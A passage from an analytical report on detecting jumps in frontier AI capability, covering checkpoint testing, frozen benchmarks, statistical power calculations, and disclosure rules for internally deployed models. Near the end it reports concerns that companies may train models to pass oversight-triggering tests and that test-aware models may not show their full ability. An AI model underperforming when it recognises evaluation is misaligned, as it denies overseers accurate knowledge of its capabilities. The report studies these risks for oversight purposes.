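Raw checkpoints also understate what a model could do if its developer finished training at that point. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints taken at 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run with models whose full training was 20 or 40 billion tokens. The checkpoints did worse on general tasks and mathematics because they had not yet received the progressively smaller updates that end a full run. Differences between checkpoints can also survive later training. Wen and colleagues gave the same mathematics training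 to OLMo3 checkpoints from 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens. On a test of graduate-level science, the earlier one then scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%. The researchers had picked these two for their contrast, so a typical pair would differ less.

Reasoning models made their gains in post-training, the stage that open releases cover least. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) used 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model and twelve that had been through different combinations of worked examples, preference training and reinforcement learning. Pretraining of the same model left well over a thousand checkpoints, but these versions come only from the ends of training stages, so a gain during reinforcement learning appears as a single step even if it built up gradually.

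## Measurements that could settle a claim of discontinuity

Frontier developers save checkpoints, as the makers of open models do, but keep them private. To decide whether a company's models jumped in ability, an analyst would need scores for those checkpoints from one test on a fixed schedule, along with the dates when each model was trained and first used, all of which can be collected with existing technology.

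### What the record would contain

A tester working to a fixed calendar would score a company's best internal model on a set date, such as the first Monday of every month, regardless of upcoming launches. The test date would therefore not depend on how well a model scores. In a month with nothing new, the tester would score the same model again, and a flat stretch would count as evidence that the best model had not improved.

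Dated milestones would connect these scores to the public record. The useful ones are the end of pretraining, the first internal use, the date of the tested snapshot and the public release, recorded the same way for every model. An analyst could then calculate release lags and see whether they had shrunk. Dates to the nearest week are precise enough, since a score rising 15 points a year rises only about 0.3 points in a week.

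First internal use needs a definition. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6, which staff received as several snapshots late in training and used more widely over time. It also cites OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was available internally for six months before release. A workable definition would be the first day on which people outside the training team could use a model for their own work.

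The test must keep the same questions and scoring for every model, so that a change of method can't alter an old score. It also needs questions hard enough to measure future models. If models improve by 15 points a year, a test as steep as ARC-AGI would go from too hard to too easy in ten months, and one as gradual as WeirdML would take a little over two years. To last two years, a test therefore needs questions spread over at least 30 points of difficulty, most of them too hard for today's best model. Testers can't measure the difficulty of a question that no model solves, so they would have to estimate it from the time people take, which Fithian found to be an uneven guide.

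OpenAI's text-prediction series is the closest thing to a frozen test that a frontier company has published. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test is a fixed snapshot of company code that the models did not train on. Log-perplexity, the average error in predicting the next token, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. Cotra and Denain put the decline at 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year since.

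The series does not meet the other requirements. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes the series' horizontal axis as the release or evaluation date, so release lags still affect it. OpenAI also admits that the amount of test data is small, and Zvi suggests that a change of tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have affected the scores.

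It also covers pretraining only. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among open reasoning models whose base versions predict text equally well, ECI scores rise 52% as fast as they do across the whole open-model frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from given, a pretraining series would miss about half of their progress. The frozen test therefore has to include finished models doing tasks.

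Tools and effort must also stay constant. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the usual standard, which is to test every model with the same prompts, criteria and temperature (a setting for how random the answers are). For models that work for hours, the tester also has to keep the software tools and the number of tokens the same. A fixed token allowance can hide part of a jump, as AISI's limit did, so the tester should publish results at two allowances, a small one for comparison with old models and the largest one the budget permits.

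Running each checkpoint through the test several times averages out random variation in its answers. It can't show whether a second training run with a different random starting point would have reached the same score at the same time, and repeating a frontier run would cost too much.

The record should include abandoned models. Medical researchers register a trial before it starts so that unwelcome results are harder to hide. AI developers could register every training run above a certain size in the same way, and the tester would score the last checkpoint of any run the developer stopped or shelved.

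Finally, before seeing the scores, the analyst should state which measure to use, which years define the old trend, how large a jump must be to count, and how many dates the analyst will examine. An analyst who chooses the measure afterwards can support either verdict. For example, Pachocki reports that once OpenAI upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, it began to produce groundbreaking answers to open mathematics problems. A count of solved problems would show a leap there, but prediction error had already been falling steeply for some time.

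### How many scores a jump requires

Suppose a tester knows the trend and takes n scores shortly before a suspected jump and n shortly after it. Let σ be the standard error of each score, independent of the others. Once the tester has subtracted the trend, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The usual convention accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real jump, which statisticians call 80% power. A jump then has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors high:

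smallest detectable jump = 2.8 × σ × √(2/n)

With the error of 1.5 points assumed earlier, this gives the following sizes.

| Scores on each side | Smallest detectable jump, in points | Months of progress at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

o1-mini beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.6 points in twelve weeks, about 5.9 more than the earlier rate of 3 points a year predicts. The largest step in the public record is thus about the smallest that single scores can reliably detect. Halving the detectable size takes four times as many scores, so the gains from extra testing shrink quickly.

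These figures are optimistic because they assume that the tester examines only one date, that the errors are independent, and that the trend is known and disturbed only by the suspected jump. The next table relaxes one assumption at a time, using four scores on each side of the suspected jump.

| Assumption | Smallest detectable jump, in points |
|---|---|
| As above | 3.0 |
| Weekly checkpoints, with ordinary advances of half a point arriving at random | 3.5 |
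| Twelve dates examined instead of one | 3.9 |
| Half of the error variance common to all four scores on a side | 4.7 |
| Trend estimated from the same eight scores | 6.1 |

Testing twelve dates for a jump, with independent tests at the 5% significance level, gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping the overall risk at 5% requires a stricter threshold for each test.

The four scores share an error when they come from checkpoints of one model whose style happens to suit the test. Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between checkpoints, so even a thousand scores on each side would not be enough to detect a jump smaller than 4.2 points. Checkpoints from several training runs would help more than extra checkpoints from one run.

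Having to estimate the trend weakens the test most. If the eight scores are evenly spaced, a steeper trend line can account for much of a jump, and the tester would need sixteen scores on each side to detect a 3-point jump again. Years of calendar scores from before the suspected jump therefore help more than a burst of tests around it, because they establish the old rate independently.

### What more frequent tests can and cannot settle

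Frequent tests are best at showing how sudden a rise was. In the earlier example of a model 3.5 points above the trend after two months, weekly scores with an error of 1.5 points would detect an overnight jump in the middle of the period about 61% of the time, at the same 5% risk of error. Two tests a week would raise that above 80%. For an excess of 6 points, weekly tests would be enough to exceed 80%. These figures assume that the analyst already suspects a particular date for the jump. Searching for the date would require somewhat more data.

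Questions about the rate of progress need time more than they need tests. When n scores are spread evenly over T years, the standard error of the rate they give is roughly

σ × √(12/n) / T

Halving the error in an estimated pace of progress takes either twice the time covered or four times as many tests. Suppose a company's AI ability jumped on a known date, and the question is whether its pace afterwards also doubled, from 15 points a year to 30. The analyst uses only the scores after the jump, so that the jump itself isn't mistaken for a faster pace.

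| Tests | Scores needed after the step | Time from first to last |
|---|---|---|
| Every two months | 4 | 6 months |
| Monthly | 6 | 5 months |
| Weekly | 14 | 13 weeks |

Testing every week instead of every two months takes about eight times as much work but only halves the time needed to confirm a change of pace. Smaller changes take longer to confirm. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's models were improving only 1.3 times as fast as before, and confirming that change would take twelve monthly scores, almost a year.

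The typical size of an advance is even harder to measure, because it affects only the scatter of the gains around the trend. With two-month intervals, the variance of a measured gain is 5.75 if advances are worth half a point and 17 if they are worth 5, and both figures include 4.5 from the errors. An observer could take ten such gains and conclude that advances are large if the sample variance exceeds 10.5. If the gains followed a normal distribution, this rule would be wrong 5% of the time when advances are small and right about 80% of the time when they are large. Telling the two sizes apart this reliably therefore takes about ten intervals, or twenty months.

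The true number is probably a dozen or more. Gains made up of a few 5-point advances are far from normally distributed, and accounting for this lowers the 80% to about 75%. Neighbouring gains also share a score, so an error in that score that inflates one gain deflates the next, and ten such gains contain less information than ten independent ones.

Comparing neighbouring scores more often would not shorten the wait. The observer would need about 66 fortnightly gains, which takes two and a half years. Halving the error to 0.75 points would help much more, because the same calculation then gives about four two-month intervals. That is too few to trust the normal approximation, since four intervals contain only two 5-point advances on average, but the wait would clearly be much shorter.

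Even if scores had no measurement error, two years of frequent testing without a 5-point advance would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with such advances happening an average of 1.5 times a year.

### What laws and pledges supply

Several laws and company promises already cover models in internal use. They concern risk, and few of them call for the scores described above.

| Source | What the developer provides | Recipient | Frequency | Capability scores |
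|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for internal use | State regulator, in confidence | Quarterly | Not required in the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same summaries | State regulator, in confidence | Quarterly | Not required in the summaries |
| EU code of practice | A general safety framework, plus a detailed report for each model on the market | European AI Office | Updates after material changes | In the detailed reports |
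| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Risks from its models, including some in internal use | The public, with redactions | February and August 2026 | Some measures of pace |
| Embedded evaluators | Access to models, data and staff | The evaluators, who then publish reports | No fixed schedule announced | Not the focus |
| OpenAI's November 2026 policy | Evidence of aligned behaviour during training | OpenAI's own decision-makers | Throughout training | Not the focus |

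*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares SB 53, signed in September 2025, with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Both laws require large developers to send regulators a quarterly summary of their assessments of the risks of using their models internally. Neither law requires developers to submit the underlying evaluation data or gives regulators an independent way to check the summary. Both also tie the public transparency report to when a company makes a model available to a third party, so public reporting follows the release schedule.

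Adding scores to the quarterly summaries would improve the record only modestly. At 15 points a year, ability grows by about 3.75 points in a quarter, and comparing one score from each side of a suspected jump can detect it only if it adds at least 6 points to that growth. Regulators would learn the date of a detectable jump to within three months.

Both laws let the developer define which changes to a model are large enough to report between the quarterly dates. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day. By March its abilities may have changed a great deal, although the company judged each adjustment immaterial. Regulators would learn of a large advance at once, but they would not learn of an equal gain made of small changes until the end of the quarter. The reports would therefore make progress look more sudden than it was.

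Pistillo calls it an open question whether the EU AI Act applies to internal deployment. Kwon and Casper think it would cover most models in serious internal use, because companies usually build them into larger systems with tools and data, and the Act treats a model inside such a system as placed on the market. But they find that for internal-only systems, regulators would mainly receive the developer's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures. Regulators would receive the detailed reports, which include evaluation results, only if a model reaches the market.

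*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's policy commits its Risk Reports to covering internal models that may pose greater risks than the public ones. Citing the February report, the paper says Anthropic tracks its pace with measures such as growth in raw computing power. The dated index scores appear in Anthropic's system cards, which come out with new models.

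Embedded evaluators could fill the gap most easily. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators lasting access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access. OpenAI has since signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each evaluation needs. Goodfire will study models during training runs, and METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

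The assignments, however, concern alignment, monitoring and safeguards. Critics in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) find the access much narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that such arrangements have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them. Measuring jumps would depend less on access to staff than on access to the checkpoints, which the assessors are due to get.

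OpenAI's own requirements are about behaviour. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, sets out safeguards from training to release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company builds a "safety case", a structured argument that a model is safe. It also reports that OpenAI now demands stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, which slows releases and so lengthens release lags.

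The same process could also produce useful dates. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. A company that stops to write such a document at set points in a run could score the checkpoint on the frozen test at the same time.

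### Publishing internal scores

Charnock and colleagues propose the most specific remedy. They want developers to report how their internal models differ from their public ones, along with the internal models' scores on a few public benchmarks relevant to AI research, such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. Developers would report after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report to an extra chapter in a system card, because developers publish system cards only when they release a model.

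Their plan would provide calendar dates and scores for unreleased models, but not a frozen test or the training history. They concede that the two benchmarks may be nearing their limits for the strongest models. Benchmark scores are also not among the four disclosures they say companies should prioritize. The closest of the four is only a broad description of how internal models differ from public ones.

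Developers' most obvious objection is that the information is valuable to rivals. Charnock and colleagues accept that it could reveal research strategy, including a new pretraining run long before the resulting model goes on sale. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call the company's published perplexity series competitively sensitive. Pachocki admits that the series gives rivals a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but he judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

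Nathan Calvin, whom Zvi quotes, infers from this decision that the numbers can't be very sensitive commercially. That doesn't follow, since OpenAI may have decided to accept some commercial harm, and the harm may differ for a company in another position. Anthropic faces a legal difficulty because it recently sold shares to the public. Zvi points out that it is in a quiet period until 14 December, and that investors could still ask afterwards why a published number was missing from its S-1.

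Publishing scores late answers much of the secrecy objection. If scores rise 15 points a year, rivals who see a score six months late see one 7.5 points below the company's current level. Researchers can still use late scores to study whether progress jumped, because that question is about the past. Late scores give no warning, however, so regulators or auditors would need them at once. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving details of model families to auditors and regulators first and to the public after a short delay. Depositing each score with an auditor on the day of the test would also stop a company from choosing later which scores to reveal.

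Disclosure might also speed up the race it is meant to reveal. A company that learns of a rival's jump may hurry, and Charnock and colleagues worry especially about figures on how much computing power a company moves to its own research. They suggest publishing only rough summaries of those figures or sharing them only with regulators. Altman and Brockman argue instead that secrecy adds pressure, because OpenAI makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured either.

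Cost is a weaker objection. Long tests in which models use tools are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power, but developers already run them for each launch, and Anthropic has evidently scored several snapshots of one model. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come from setting up the reporting. Monthly tests on a frozen benchmark would cost more than their 90-day schedule, but very little compared with a frontier training run.

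Comparing companies raises a technical problem. Models that cut text into different tokens have different perplexities even if they predict equally well, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as saying that the labs' scores are not directly comparable. He proposes a measure per byte of text:

bits per byte = log-perplexity / (0.693 × average bytes per token)

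A model with a log-perplexity of 0.80 and four bytes per token uses 0.289 bits per byte. A rival with 0.95 and five bytes per token uses 0.274, so it predicts better although its score per token is worse. Microsoft avoided this problem because its model MAI-2 Base uses OpenAI's tokenizer. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran the same held-out test on MAI-2 Base, which scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Two companies can therefore use the same frozen test with its owner's permission. A study of jumps doesn't need a shared test, because it compares each company's models with that company's earlier ones.

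Gaming is the most serious objection. Kwon and Casper warn that if test results trigger oversight, companies may train their models to pass. Keeping the questions secret helps, as does holding back a set of them until someone claims a jump. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested, and a model that recognises a test may not show its full ability.

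OpenAI's proposal would make gaming more tempting because it uses perplexity both to track progress and to limit it. Altman and Brockman want perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to define thresholds that a company may cross only after showing that its safeguards are sufficient. A company near a threshold could stop improving its base model and put its effort into post-training. Ivanov's estimate suggests that progress could continue at about half the usual pace while perplexity stayed flat. Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a date, so the series published so far predates any such incentive.

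Someone outside the company must also be able to check the scores. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate what its internal models can do, and they point to METR's early-2026 exercise with four companies as a way to verify such reports. Repeating that exercise on a fixed date every quarter, with the same frozen test for all participants, would turn it into a series. The companies would have to give up their right to leave silently, because a missing company would leave the same kind of gap as a missing model.
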